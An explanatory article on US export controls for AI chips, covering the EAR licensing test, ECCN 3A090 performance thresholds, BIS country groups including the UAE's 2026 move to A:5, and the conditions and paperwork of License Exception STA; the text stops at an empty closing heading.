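# License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) and how US country groups decide the licensing of AI chips

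## How US export licensing works and where AI chips fall in it

The United States controls exports of commercial goods, software and technical know-how through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. The EAR also cover "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses, and some military goods. Most exports need no government permission. For the rest, an exporter needs either an individual license from BIS or a license exception, a standing permission open to anyone who meets its conditions.

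US export licensing depends heavily on the destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, some for close partners and some for countries of concern, and bases its license requirements and exceptions on them. License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) lets exporters ship many controlled goods to the most trusted group, A:5, without an individual license if the parties complete certain paperwork. AI chips have a separate rule that relies on the same groups. In July 2026 BIS moved the United Arab Emirates out of two groups of concern and into A:5, with conditions that other A:5 countries do not face. The effect of such a move depends on how exporters determine whether a shipment needs a license and on the legal category of the chip or server.

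### What the rules cover

BIS has jurisdiction over items that are "subject to the EAR." Its *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines these to include every item in the United States, even goods in transit, and every US-origin item anywhere in the world. Under the "de minimis" rule, a foreign-made product is also subject to the EAR if controlled US content exceeds 25 percent of its value, or 10 percent if it is going to a country such as Iran. For some sensitive items, any controlled US content is enough. The "foreign direct product" rules cover certain foreign-made goods that are the direct product of specified US technology or software, or of a plant that is itself a direct product of that technology, even if the goods contain no US parts.

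Nvidia designs its processors in California, but the manufacturer TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan using US software and equipment. A chip that goes straight from Taiwan to a buyer in Malaysia never enters the United States, yet it is subject to the EAR under the direct product rule for advanced computing. That rule covers shipments to any country, and BIS kept that reach when it rewrote the chip rules in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's analysis, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

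US jurisdiction over an item also continues after its first sale. If a company in Texas ships a server to Germany, that is an export. If the German buyer sends it on to Turkey, that is a reexport, and the buyer has to check the US rules much as the Texas company did. If the buyer instead sells it to another firm in Germany, or keeps it but changes its use, that is an in-country transfer. A license that BIS granted for one end user does not automatically cover the next.

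Technology and source code can be exported without leaving the country. Showing controlled chip designs to a foreign engineer in Texas is a "release", which BIS treats as a "deemed export" to the engineer's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. US green card holders do not count as foreign nationals for this purpose. A similar rule applies abroad, so a Dutch company may need to treat sharing controlled US technology with a Chinese employee in the Netherlands as a reexport to China.

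BIS explicitly warns that being subject to the EAR does not by itself mean an item needs a license. The exporter still has to apply the rest of the test to find out. Published information and software are generally outside the EAR, as are the results of fundamental research. Goods that other agencies exclusively control, such as the weapons that the State Department licenses, are also outside it.

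### The licensing test

The 29 steps in BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* depend on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. BIS also asks what else the recipient does, because helping a weapons program by arranging its finance or freight can be a violation too.

**Classification.** The exporter starts with the Commerce Control List, which BIS divides into ten categories, each with the same five product groups. Every entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In 3A090, the entry for AI chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for finished equipment and components, rather than software (D) or technology (E). An item that is subject to the EAR but not on the list is classified as EAR99. Exporters normally classify their own products. They can ask BIS for a ruling, but a company that misclassifies a product is still liable if it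 ships without a required license.

Each ECCN lists the **reasons for control**, such as national security (NS), regional stability (RS), missile technology (MT), encryption (EI) or anti-terrorism (AT). An item can have several. For example, ECCN 6A007, which covers gravity meters, has NS, MT and AT controls, and an exporter has to meet the requirements of all three.

For most items, the exporter then checks the destination on BIS's *Commerce Country Chart*, a grid with a row for each country and sixteen columns for the reasons for control. Some reasons have more than one column because BIS applies them more strictly to some items than to others. An X where the country's row meets the item's column means the shipment needs a license unless an exception applies. Afghanistan has an X in twelve columns and Argentina in eight, so a product can need a license for Afghanistan but not for Argentina.

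The Commerce Country Chart does not apply to Cuba, Iran, North Korea or Syria, which have their own embargo rules, and some ECCNs, including those for AI chips, state their license requirements outside it. The regional stability (RS) control on AI chips does not use the chart's RS columns. Instead, BIS specifies the countries covered in section 742.6 of the EAR, most of them by country group. Someone who classifies an AI chip correctly, sees "RS" and looks for an X in the chart could easily reach the wrong answer.

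Even if the Commerce Country Chart has no X for an item and destination, an export can require a license because of who the buyer is or what the buyer plans to do with the item. BIS restricts dealings with companies on its Entity List, with people who have lost their export privileges, and with a range of military, weapons-related and supercomputing projects. These restrictions can apply to EAR99 items, which are not on the Commerce Control List, so exporting an office chair can be illegal if the recipient is on a restricted list. License exceptions rarely apply in these cases.

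The test has three possible results:

- **No license required.** Nothing in the rules calls for a license, and the exporter ships under the designation "NLR". No exception is necessary, because there is no requirement to lift.
- **License exception.** A license requirement exists, but a standing permission in part 740 of the EAR lifts it for shipments that meet stated conditions.
- **License.** The exporter applies to BIS and waits for a decision.

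BIS sometimes calls both of the first two results "license-free", but an exporter who uses an exception takes on more obligations. BIS's *License Exceptions* explains that the exporter certifies that the shipment meets all of the exception's terms and must keep records of it. If any condition turns out not to be met, the exporter has shipped without a license. BIS can also suspend or revoke an exception without notice, and can order a shipment already on its way to turn back. The exceptions are largely unavailable for embargoed and sanctioned countries, which include Iran, Cuba, Russia and Belarus according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024).

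A license requirement can also be close to a formality for one buyer and close to a ban for another. BIS publishes a review policy for each kind of application, and the policy often matters more than the requirement. When BIS (2023) revised the AI chip controls, it adopted a presumption of approval for most destinations that needed a license and a presumption of denial for Macau and the countries in group D:5, which are under US arms embargoes and include China. The policy can change while the requirement stays the same. In January 2026, BIS announced in the Federal Register (2026) that it would consider applications to sell certain chips to China case by case instead of presuming denial, though those chips still needed a license.

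### Which chips count as advanced computing items

In October 2022, BIS created ECCN 3A090 for AI chips and ECCN 4A090 for computers that contain them. These and related items are usually called "advanced computing items". The law firm Holland & Knight's guide *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) defines the term as the items in those two ECCNs, the matching ".z" paragraphs elsewhere on the Commerce Control List, and the associated software and technology.

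The first version of 3A090 drew complaints. One commenter told BIS that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the rule. BIS disagreed, but in October 2023 it rewrote the entry with a simpler calculation. The new version rests on two numbers. The main one is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and neural networks consist largely of this step. The formula doubles MacTOPS because manufacturers' datasheets count the multiplication and the addition separately, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the datasheet's figure in teraflops (trillions of operations per second). Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Many chips can work at several sizes, and the exporter uses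 whichever gives the highest TPP. Multiplying by bit length makes speeds at different sizes comparable, so a chip that doubles its speed by halving the size of its numbers gets the same TPP as before.

The other number is performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

The die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. The applicable die area, in square millimeters, includes only logic dies with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional designs that manufacturers adopted at around the 16-nanometer generation.

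An integrated circuit falls under 3A090.a or 3A090.b if it meets both conditions in any one row:

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 or more, but under 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but under 5.92 |

Nvidia's H100 is the data-center processor behind many of the large AI models of 2023 and 2024. Its fastest version performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which is a MacTOPS of about 494.7. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 494.7 × 16, or roughly 15,830. The TPP is the same at 8 bits, where the chip is twice as fast. The die measures 814 square millimeters, so the performance density is about 19.4. The H100 falls in 3A090.a on either row, with more than three times the required TPP.

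Nvidia's datasheet advertises 1,979 teraflops for the H100 at 16 bits, but that figure assumes "sparsity", a technique for skipping multiplications by zero. The EAR define TPP without sparsity, so an exporter who used the datasheet figure would get a TPP twice as high as the legal one.

Press coverage of the November 2026 rule is roughly consistent with the figure of 15,830 TPP per chip. The rule sets a threshold of 12 million TPP for computing power that a data center provides to certain companies. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, put that at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. At 15,830 TPP per chip, the threshold equals about 758 chips.

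The rule also measures density because otherwise a buyer could assemble a powerful cluster from many small, efficient chips, each below the TPP limit. For example, a data-center chip with a TPP of 2,000, about an eighth of the H100's, has a density of 6.7 if its die is 300 square millimeters, and it falls under 3A090.a along with the H100. With a die of 500 square millimeters, its density is 4 and it falls under 3A090.b. With a die of 800 square millimeters, its density is 2.5 and neither paragraph covers it.

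3A090 also excludes chips that have a TPP under 4,800 and were not designed or marketed for data centers. Most gaming graphics cards qualify for this exclusion, but Nvidia's RTX 4090 does not because its TPP is about 5,300.

The entry's third paragraph, 3A090.c, covers high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor. Its license requirement applies to fewer destinations, only Macau and D:5 countries. Exports to countries that are only in the other groups of concern can go without a license (NLR) if the end user and end use are not restricted.

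These thresholds date from October 2023, and Morrison Foerster lists no change to them among the main provisions of the November 2026 rule. Chips have become much faster since then. Practically every leading data-center AI processor now on sale has a TPP above 4,800, except models that designers deliberately slowed down for the Chinese market, so the thresholds no longer separate the faster of these products from the slower ones. BIS has begun to add higher thresholds for particular purposes. The January 2026 policy on China applies to chips with a TPP under 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, and the Federal Register notice gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples.

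BIS sometimes asks for more than the designer's own figure for a chip's score. Its January 2025 rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), requires factories that make or package certain advanced logic chips to presume that the chips belong in 3A090.a and are meant for data centers, unless the parties overcome the presumption by one of the permitted routes. The aim is to stop customers from ordering AI processors by describing them as less powerful chips. For the sales to China that BIS reviews case by case, the exporter also needs an independent laboratory in the United States to confirm the chip's specifications, including TPP.

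### Servers and the ".z" paragraphs

Most buyers order circuit boards, servers or whole racks rather than bare chips, and each of these products needs its own classification. ECCN 4A090 covers computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain at least one chip meeting the limits in 3A090.a or 3A090.b. The scores of the chips in a server are not added together, so 4A090 covers a server with a single H100 but not one with eight processors of TPP 1,000 each.

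Many servers also have other functions that BIS controls, most often encryption. An AI server that encrypts data may belong in ECCN 5A002, the entry for encryption hardware, or in 5A992, which includes mass-market encryption products. Without a special provision, classifying a server under one of those entries could remove it from the AI chip controls. The 2022 rule addressed this with a catch-all covering any other item on the list that met the chip or computer parameters. In 2023 BIS replaced the catch-all with new ".z" paragraphs in nine ECCNs, including 5A002.z and 5A992.z. A server in 5A002.z is an encryption product that also reaches the performance levels of 3A090 or 4A090, so it is subject to both the controls of 5A002 and the regional stability control on AI chips.

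Two servers with identical processors can be controlled for different reasons. A server classified under 4A090 is controlled for regional stability and anti-terrorism, while one classified under 5A002.z is also controlled for national security and encryption.

Suppose both servers are going to a German company with no Chinese parent. Neither the chip control nor the anti-terrorism control requires a license for Germany, so the 4A090 server can go as NLR. The 5A002.z server is also subject to the national security column of the Country Chart, which has an X for nearly every country, including Germany. Its exporter needs a license or an exception, and will usually rely on License Exception ENC, which is for encryption products and has conditions the exporter must meet. It is therefore risky to speak of a single rule for AI servers, because a change in a country's status can lift one of a server's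 controls and leave another in place.

Software and technology have their own entries on the list. For example, ECCN 3E001 covers technology for developing or producing 3A090 chips, so a chip company that employs foreign engineers has to consider export controls when it releases design files to them, as well as when it ships hardware. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which created a worldwide license requirement for AI chips, also added ECCN 4E091 for the unpublished weights (the numerical parameters a model learns in training) of the most advanced AI models. BIS never enforced the rule, and Holland & Knight notes that the rule's formal rescission in November 2026 removed 4E091.

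BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November 2026 chip rule, calls AI chips "Super Intelligence" or "SI" semiconductors. A footnote attributes the wording to Executive Order 14434, under which these terms replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The press release from BIS (2026) likewise describes "super intelligence (SI) chips and servers". The new terms refer to the same hardware as before, the items in 3A090, 4A090 and the .z paragraphs, including the H100.

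## What the country groups are and what each one does

BIS publishes the country groups in *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* of the EAR, the part on license exceptions. There are four groups, A, B, D and E, and C is reserved. All but B have numbered columns, and an X in a column makes a country a member of that subgroup. A country can have several X's and appear under more than one letter. The memberships below are as of August 2026, a month after the UAE's move.

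| Group | Basis for membership | Members |
|---|---|---|
| A:1 | Wassenaar Arrangement (conventional arms and dual-use goods), except Malta, Russia and Ukraine | Most of Europe, Japan, India, Mexico and others |
| A:2 | Missile Technology Control Regime, except Russia | Much of Europe, Japan, Brazil, India and others |
| A:3 | Australia Group (chemical and biological weapons) | Most of Europe, South Korea, India, Mexico and others |
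| A:4 | Nuclear Suppliers Group, except China, Russia and Belarus | Most of Europe, Japan, Kazakhstan, South Africa and others |
| A:5 | BIS's choice | 38 countries, including Germany, Japan, India, Turkey and the UAE |
| A:6 | BIS's choice | Albania, Cyprus, Israel, Malta, Mexico, Singapore, South Africa, Taiwan |
| B | BIS's choice | Most of the world, but not China, Russia or Vietnam |
| D:1 | National security concern | China, Russia, Vietnam, Kazakhstan and others |
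| D:2 | Nuclear concern | Israel, Pakistan, Iran, Russia and others |
| D:3 | Chemical and biological weapons concern | China, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Taiwan and others |
| D:4 | Missile technology concern | China, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and others |
| D:5 | US arms embargo | China, Russia, Iran, Sudan and others |
| E:1 | Support for terrorism | Iran, North Korea, Syria |
| E:2 | Unilateral US embargo | Cuba |

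Columns A:1 to A:4 correspond to four international arrangements whose members coordinate their export controls, but BIS leaves out some of the members. Russia, for example, belongs to three of the arrangements but has no X in any of the four columns.

A:5 and A:6 are the two groups eligible for STA, A:5 for the wide version and A:6 for a narrow one. Neither is based on membership in an outside regime. Group A had only four columns in the 2012 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, and A:5 and A:6 had been added by the 2014 edition. The 38 countries now in A:5 are all in A:1 as well, except the UAE, which is in none of the first four columns.

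Exports to Group B countries can qualify for a set of license exceptions for less sensitive items. BIS describes three of them in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). GBS covers certain items under the lighter of the two national security controls, LVS covers low-value shipments, and TSR covers some software and technology if the recipient gives written assurances about passing it on. Learn Export Compliance, a training company's site, describes Group B as the countries the United States trusts at a basic level in trade. That description is generous, since ten Group B countries, including Somalia and Sudan, are under US arms embargoes. No D:1 country is in Group B, so D:1 countries do not get these exceptions.

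The column headings for D:1 to D:4 name a concern, but the list gives no formal test for which countries belong. BIS takes D:5 from the State Department's list of countries under arms embargo, and if the two lists differ, the State Department's prevails. BIS removed Cambodia from D:5 in February 2026, after the White House announced in October 2025 that the United States had lifted its embargo on the country. Cambodia is still in D:1.

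Macau is in D:1, D:3 and D:4 but not D:5, so BIS has to name it separately in rules aimed at China, which often refer to "Country Group D:5 or Macau." Hong Kong has no entry of its own, and Morrison Foerster notes that the United States treats it as part of China for export control purposes.

### Country groups and the Commerce Country Chart

The country groups are easy to confuse with the Commerce Country Chart because both are grids of countries and X's, and both are titled "Supplement No. 1" (the chart to part 738, the groups to part 740). An X in the chart indicates a license requirement, but an X in the country groups shows only that a country belongs to a group, and the effect of membership depends on which other rules refer to that group.

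According to Learn Export Compliance, exporters mainly use the country groups after the chart shows that a license is required, to check whether an exception lifts that requirement. Some exceptions are open only to countries in a particular group, as GBS is to Group B, while others are generally open but exclude certain groups. No group has a single list of privileges, so the exporter has to read the terms of each exception.

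BIS says in the Federal Register that taking the UAE out of D:3 and D:4 removed none of the license requirements that come from the Commerce Control List. A drone part controlled for missile technology reasons still needs authorization for the UAE, as it did before the change, but the exporter now has more license exceptions to choose from.

### How the groups came to trigger license requirements

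The roles of the chart and the groups have never been fully separate. For certain chemicals, for instance, BIS requires a license for exports to every destination except the countries in A:3, so membership in A:3 decides whether the exporter needs a license.

In October 2023 BIS extended its license requirement for AI chips to countries in D:1, D:4 and D:5. The requirement for these chips then depended on a country's group instead of the Commerce Country Chart.

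BIS drew up these groups for other purposes, and the results can look odd. Bahrain, Egypt, Jordan, Kuwait, Oman, Pakistan, Qatar and Saudi Arabia are in neither D:1 nor D:5. The chip requirement covers them only because they are in D:4, the missile technology group, which concerns rockets and drones. This is why a chip bound for a commercial data center in Riyadh needs a license.

BIS also uses D:5 to classify companies. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that the headquarters rule applies to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in D:5 or Macau, even if the company itself is somewhere else. For example, a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Germany needs a license because its parent is in a D:5 country, even though Germany is in A:5.

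The November 2026 rule made chip licensing depend less on country groups. BIS added a license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil by name, citing the risk that chips sent there end up elsewhere. None of the five is in Group D, and Singapore is in A:6. BIS also listed "downgrading the country's status" among the steps it may take against governments that tolerate evasion of the rule, so a country could be moved to a less favorable group for lax enforcement.

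### What a D:3 or D:4 listing does

A listing in D:3 (chemical and biological) or D:4 (missile technology) mainly narrows the exceptions for items with those controls. BIS set out the effects in the Federal Register when it ended them for the UAE, which had been in both groups:

- **TMP**, for temporary shipments, did not cover items with chemical, biological or missile controls that were passing through the United States on the way to the UAE, or going there for marketing or display. BIS's example is a missile-controlled drone, which an exporter could not take to a defense trade show in the UAE under TMP.
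- **GOV**, for governments, and **APR**, for certain reexports, were generally unavailable for missile-controlled items.
- **TSU**, for some kinds of software and technology, and **AVS**, for aircraft, ships and spacecraft, were available for missile-controlled items only with restrictions.
- **ACE**, for cybersecurity tools, and **BAG**, for travelers' baggage, each had some provisions that did not apply.

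BIS can set different rules for government and private buyers in the same country, as it does in ACE. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), exporters generally cannot use ACE to send cybersecurity items to a government body in any Group D country. Within Group D, the limits on private buyers apply only in D:1 and D:5 countries. A company in Saudi Arabia, which is in D:3 and D:4, could therefore receive tools under ACE that a Saudi ministry could not.

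None of this affects an item that needs no license. A country's D:3 listing makes no difference to someone selling it office software, for example. The chip rule does not use D:3, so a D:3 listing has no effect on whether an AI chip needs a license.

D:4 has two further effects that do reach ordinary goods. The first is in section 744.3 of the EAR, which the eCFR's *Restrictions on certain rocket systems* gives in full; the eCFR is the government's online edition of its regulations. An exporter needs a license for any item subject to the EAR if the exporter knows it will go into certain missile or drone work. The limits cover the whole life of the system, from design and production to maintenance and repair. There are three cases:

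1. The work is on a rocket or drone with a range of at least 300 kilometers, and it takes place in a D:4 country or a D:4 country is doing it.
2. The rocket or drone, whatever its range, is for delivering chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. This applies anywhere in the world, apart from the nuclear delivery programs of NATO governments that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear weapons states.
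3. The work is in or by a D:4 country, and the exporter cannot find out the system's range or whether it is for delivering such weapons.

"Rocket" includes space launchers and scientific sounding rockets, and "drone" includes target and reconnaissance drones, so the limits apply to some civilian programs. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* call section 744.3 a "catch-all" because it covers items that are not themselves controlled for missile reasons. A general-purpose server could need a license under this section if the seller knew that a Saudi manufacturer would use it to design a long-range drone.

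The third case matters most in practice for exporters who don't know a drone's range. If they know that the item is for a drone program, this section requires a license to export it to a D:4 country, but not to most other countries. No license exception applies. BIS reviews applications case by case and denies them if the export would make a material contribution to the spread of these systems.

Country groups also restrict what people may do. Section 744.6, in the eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, bars Americans from supporting missile work in or by a D:4 country without a license, even if no US product is involved. The ban also covers Cuba, through E:2. "Support" includes shipping foreign goods between foreign countries, financing, freight forwarding, and any job or contract that the person knows may assist the work. An American engineer servicing a French-made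 component for a missile program in a D:4 country could need a BIS license. The section does not apply to activities that another agency, such as the State Department, already controls.

Section 744.6 also restricts what Americans can do for advanced chip factories in D:5 countries and Macau. The restrictions do not apply to an individual American who works for a company headquartered in the United States or an A:5 or A:6 country, unless a D:5 or Macau entity owns a majority of the company. This exception can cover an American engineer at a Dutch toolmaker but not one at a Malaysian toolmaker.

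### Countries in more than one group

Many countries are in a group of partners and a group of concern at once:

| Country | Group A | Group B | Group D |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | A:1, A:2, A:3, A:5 | Yes | None |
| Singapore | A:6 | Yes | None |
| Taiwan | A:6 | Yes | D:3 |
| Israel | A:6 | Yes | D:2, D:3, D:4 |
| China | None | No | D:1, D:3, D:4, D:5 |

In the 2008 version of the Export Administration Regulations' *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, India and Israel both had X's in Group D for nuclear, chemical and biological, and missile concerns. BIS has since removed India's Group D entries and put it in A:5, although India is still not in A:4, the Nuclear Suppliers Group column. Israel still has the same three X's and is also in A:6.

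Singapore and Taiwan are in none of the columns for the four international arrangements. Learn Export Compliance points out that BIS still counts their governments as "cooperating governments" for License Exception GOV, along with those of the A:1 countries. BIS did this by naming the two individually, which is another reason not to infer a country's treatment from its group alone.

BIS's license requirement for AI chips covers destinations in Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, "excluding any destination also specified in Country Groups A:5 or A:6." A country in both a listed D group and A:5 or A:6 is therefore not subject to this requirement.

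Israel is in D:4, which would bring it under the chip license requirement, but it is exempt because it is also in A:6. An exporter therefore does not need a license under this rule to send an AI chip to an Israeli company, provided that the company has no parent in D:5 or Macau and no end-use restriction applies. If BIS removed Israel from A:6 and changed nothing else, Israel would face the same requirement as Saudi Arabia.

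Israel is the only country that the clause helps on the August 2026 list. Taiwan does not need it, because D:3 does not trigger the chip requirement. Cyprus needed it in January 2024, when the Code of Federal Regulations listed the country in both A:6 and D:5, but Cyprus has since left Group D. The exclusion leaves 45 destinations in D:1, D:4 and D:5. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) gives a similar figure, about 40, for the countries that the chip requirement covered before the November rule.

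The exclusion is part of the chip rule and does not cancel Israel's D:4 listing under other rules. Section 744.3 has no such exclusion, so a US supplier who knows that its ordinary ball bearings will go into an Israeli drone with a range of 300 kilometers needs a license, even though an AI chip for an Israeli data center does not. License Exception ACE has a similar but narrower provision, with terms that date from 2022. It lets exporters send cybersecurity items to the national incident response team of a Group D country that is also in A:6, for purposes such as responding to an attack.

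Some chip rules also treat A:6 countries less favorably than A:5 countries. The November 2026 rule makes it easier for factories to ship advanced chips if their designer can qualify as "authorized." Holland & Knight reports that only designers headquartered in A:1 or A:5 countries or in Taiwan can qualify, which leaves out Israel. An Israeli data center can buy Nvidia's processors without a license under the country-based rule, but an Israeli startup that designs its own advanced chip can face a license requirement when the factory ships it, unless BIS has already approved the startup.

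## What License Exception STA permits and what it demands

STA came out of a review of US export controls that President Obama ordered in August 2009. The reviewers concluded that the system was too complicated and that the government was trying to protect so much that it couldn't concentrate on what mattered most. BIS proposed STA in December 2010 and adopted it in June 2011 as an initial step in a larger reform. BIS limited the exception to countries where it saw a low risk of misuse.

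BIS's *Export Control Modernization* (2010) proposed a much broader STA than the one adopted. It offered a wide version for 37 countries, a narrower one for Albania and Israel, and the narrower one for civilian uses only in 125 more countries, including Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kazakhstan. The final rule, BIS's *Export Control Reform Initiative* (2011), dropped the 125-country tier and gave 36 countries the wide version and eight the narrow one. Those lists became Country Groups A:5 and A:6. A:5 now consists of the original 36 countries plus India, which started on the narrow list, and the UAE, which was on none of the 2010 lists. A:6 has since lost Hong Kong and added Cyprus and Mexico.

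Some companies asked BIS in 2011 why it didn't just delete the X's for these countries from the Commerce Country Chart. BIS replied that with an exception, it could cut the licensing burden while foreign buyers would still learn that they could not resell the goods freely, and the parties would still keep records that BIS could inspect. The EAR generally do not require a seller to tell a foreign buyer about the rules, so an item shipped as NLR (no license required) can pass to a new owner abroad who doesn't know that US law still applies to it.

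### STA compared with a license

STA is optional. An exporter can apply for a license instead, or use another exception if one fits.

A license applicant describes the product and the parties to BIS and then waits for an answer. An exporter using STA doesn't contact BIS before shipping and deals with the buyer instead. BIS estimated in 2010 that the paperwork would take about an hour per transaction. BIS's *Proposed Enhancements and Simplification of License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA)* (2023) compares the two routes:

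| | STA | BIS license |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | No limit | The quantity on the license |
| Value | No general limit | The value on the license, usually with a tolerance of up to 10 percent |
| Time | Same day, if the parties meet the conditions | About 40 days on average |
| Resale within the buyer's country | No new authorization, unless an end-use or end-user rule applies | Only as the license allows |
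| Reexport under License Exception APR | Not under paragraphs (a) and (b) | Allowed, unless the license forbids it |

The last row is the only point on which BIS concedes that a license is better for the buyer. Under STA, the exporter also bears the risk of misjudging the item, the buyer or the use, because the government does not review the sale beforehand. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) describes STA as "not a blanket authorization".

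### Which items qualify

The full text of STA is in section 740.20 of the EAR, which the eCFR's *License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization (STA)* reproduces as of August 2026. An exporter can use STA only if it covers every reason for control that creates a license requirement for the item and destination. If an item needs a license for two reasons and STA covers only one, the exporter needs another exception or a license.

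There are two permissions:

- **For A:5 countries**, STA covers six reasons for control: national security (NS), chemical and biological weapons (CB), nuclear nonproliferation (NP), regional stability (RS), crime control (CC) and "significant items" (SI). An item can have any combination of these.
- **For A:6 countries**, STA covers national security controls only, and only for items that the ECCN does not mark as too sensitive.

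The gap between STA's broad and narrow permissions is large for some businesses. One company told BIS in 2011 that it held about 100 licenses for chemical plant equipment in ECCN 2B350 and was losing sales because it needed them. Its main customers were in Taiwan, Singapore, China and Israel. STA did not help, because 2B350 has a chemical and biological control and the narrow permission covers only national security controls. BIS declined to widen the permission, citing foreign policy.

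A control affects STA eligibility only if it requires a license for the destination. For example, most ECCNs have an anti-terrorism (AT) control, and neither permission mentions AT. The AT control does not block STA, because in 2011 it required a license for only five countries, none of them eligible for STA.

Being in an eligible country is not always enough either. In the UAE, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), STA is available to the government and to companies BIS has approved.

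### What STA excludes

STA can lift only the license requirements in part 742 of the EAR, which are based on an item's reasons for control. It does not lift those in part 744, which covers restricted buyers and uses, or part 746, which covers embargoes. A German company on the Entity List therefore cannot receive goods under STA, even though Germany is in A:5.

Some items are ineligible for every country:

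- items with an encryption (EI) control
- items with a missile technology (MT) control, except some drones
- items controlled as chemical weapons, for surreptitious listening or because of short supply
- most firearms, short-barreled shotguns, and equipment for executions, torture or physical restraint
- the more dangerous pathogens and toxins, and the technology for them
- some advanced technology for gas turbine engines, certain optical sensors, and some microwave components unless they are for civil telecommunications
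- items that another agency exclusively controls

BIS's 2010 proposal would have let encryption items go to all 37 countries on the wide list under STA. The final rule excluded these items because BIS decided that STA was the wrong way to handle the government's interests in encryption. As a result, an AI server classified under 5A002.z, the encryption entry, is ineligible for STA even for shipments to Germany.

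BIS has also narrowed STA over time. In 2011, exporters could use STA to send some of the optical sensors in ECCN 6A002 to the 36 countries, but the current text excludes the whole entry.

Exporters have to check two places for exclusions, section 740.20 and the ECCN itself. Some ECCNs have a paragraph on STA that, unlike the paragraphs on other exceptions, lists what the exception does *not* cover. In 2011 several commenters misread these paragraphs as ruling out STA for all destinations, when they applied only to the eight countries on the narrow list. By 2023, 142 ECCNs had such a paragraph, and in 25 of them the exclusion also applied to A:5. BIS acknowledged that using two overlapping methods was unnecessarily complex.

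### The 2026 opening for drones

For more than fourteen years STA excluded every item with a missile technology control. In 2011 two commenters asked for limited exceptions, one for items nuclear power plants need and one for flight safety equipment. BIS answered that it had no discretion because of the Export Administration Act and the US commitment to follow Missile Technology Control Regime guidelines. Congress has since replaced that act.

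BIS made the first exception in January 2026, following an executive order on speeding up exports of American civilian drones. For exports to A:5 countries, the rule in the Federal Register (2026) opened STA to civilian drones in ECCN 9A012 with a range of at least 300 kilometers and to drones in ECCN 9A120 that can spray more than 20 liters. Neither qualifies if it can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometers, the threshold for the regime's most sensitive category. Before the rule, exporters typically needed a license to send these drones anywhere except Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. BIS expected the rule to reduce license applications by only about 30 a year.

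A second rule, effective August 13, 2026, extended STA eligibility to military drones in ECCN 9A610, according to DLA Piper (2026) and Steptoe's *Critical Updates to Certain US Export Controls for UAVs*. The weight and range limit and the extra conditions for military items still apply. The same rule made STA unnecessary for many smaller civilian drones. According to Steptoe, a drone with an endurance under three hours and a range under 300 kilometers now generally has only an anti-terrorism control, so it can go to most countries with no license required (NLR). The exceptions include drones with certain sensitive cameras, lasers or navigation equipment.

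### The paperwork

If the item and destination qualify, the exporter has four things to do for a shipment of physical goods.

1. **Give the buyer the ECCN.** The exporter does this once for each item and buyer, unless the classification changes. The buyer can rely on the ECCN when it resells the item, unless it knows that the ECCN is wrong.
2. **Get a signed statement from the buyer before shipping.** The EAR call this the prior consignee statement. The consignee is the party that receives the goods.
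3. **Tell the buyer in writing, with each shipment, that the goods are moving under STA.** An email is enough. If only part of the shipment is under STA, the notice has to specify which items.
4. **Keep a log that matches each shipment to a statement.** Ordinary business records will do if they show the link.

Exporters also report some sensitive items to BIS after exporting them to a destination outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, such as the UAE.

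In the prior consignee statement, the buyer confirms that it:

- knows that the items, which the statement describes and lists by ECCN, will ship under STA
- has received the ECCNs from the seller
- understands that it cannot later reexport the items under paragraph (a) or (b) of License Exception APR
- will get a statement from its own customer if it uses STA to pass the items on
- will not send the items to any destination, use or user that the EAR prohibit
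- will give the US government copies of the statement and other relevant export records

Under the fourth undertaking, anyone who uses STA to pass the item on has to bind the next recipient to the same terms.

BIS publishes templates for the buyer's statement but does not require a particular form. One statement can cover repeated shipments of the same items between the same parties, and it can cover several companies that work together in a production network. Government bodies in A:5 and A:6 countries do not have to sign one.

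Exporters disliked the statement from the beginning. Several told BIS in 2011 that foreign customers were often reluctant or unwilling to acknowledge US jurisdiction over goods they had bought. Another commenter argued that BIS contradicted itself by calling the countries low-risk while demanding assurances from buyers there. BIS answered that the risk is low only while the goods stay within the eligible countries, and that the statement is meant to keep them there. That is a reasonable answer, but it doesn't help an exporter whose customer refuses to sign.

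### Why the buyer loses part of License Exception APR

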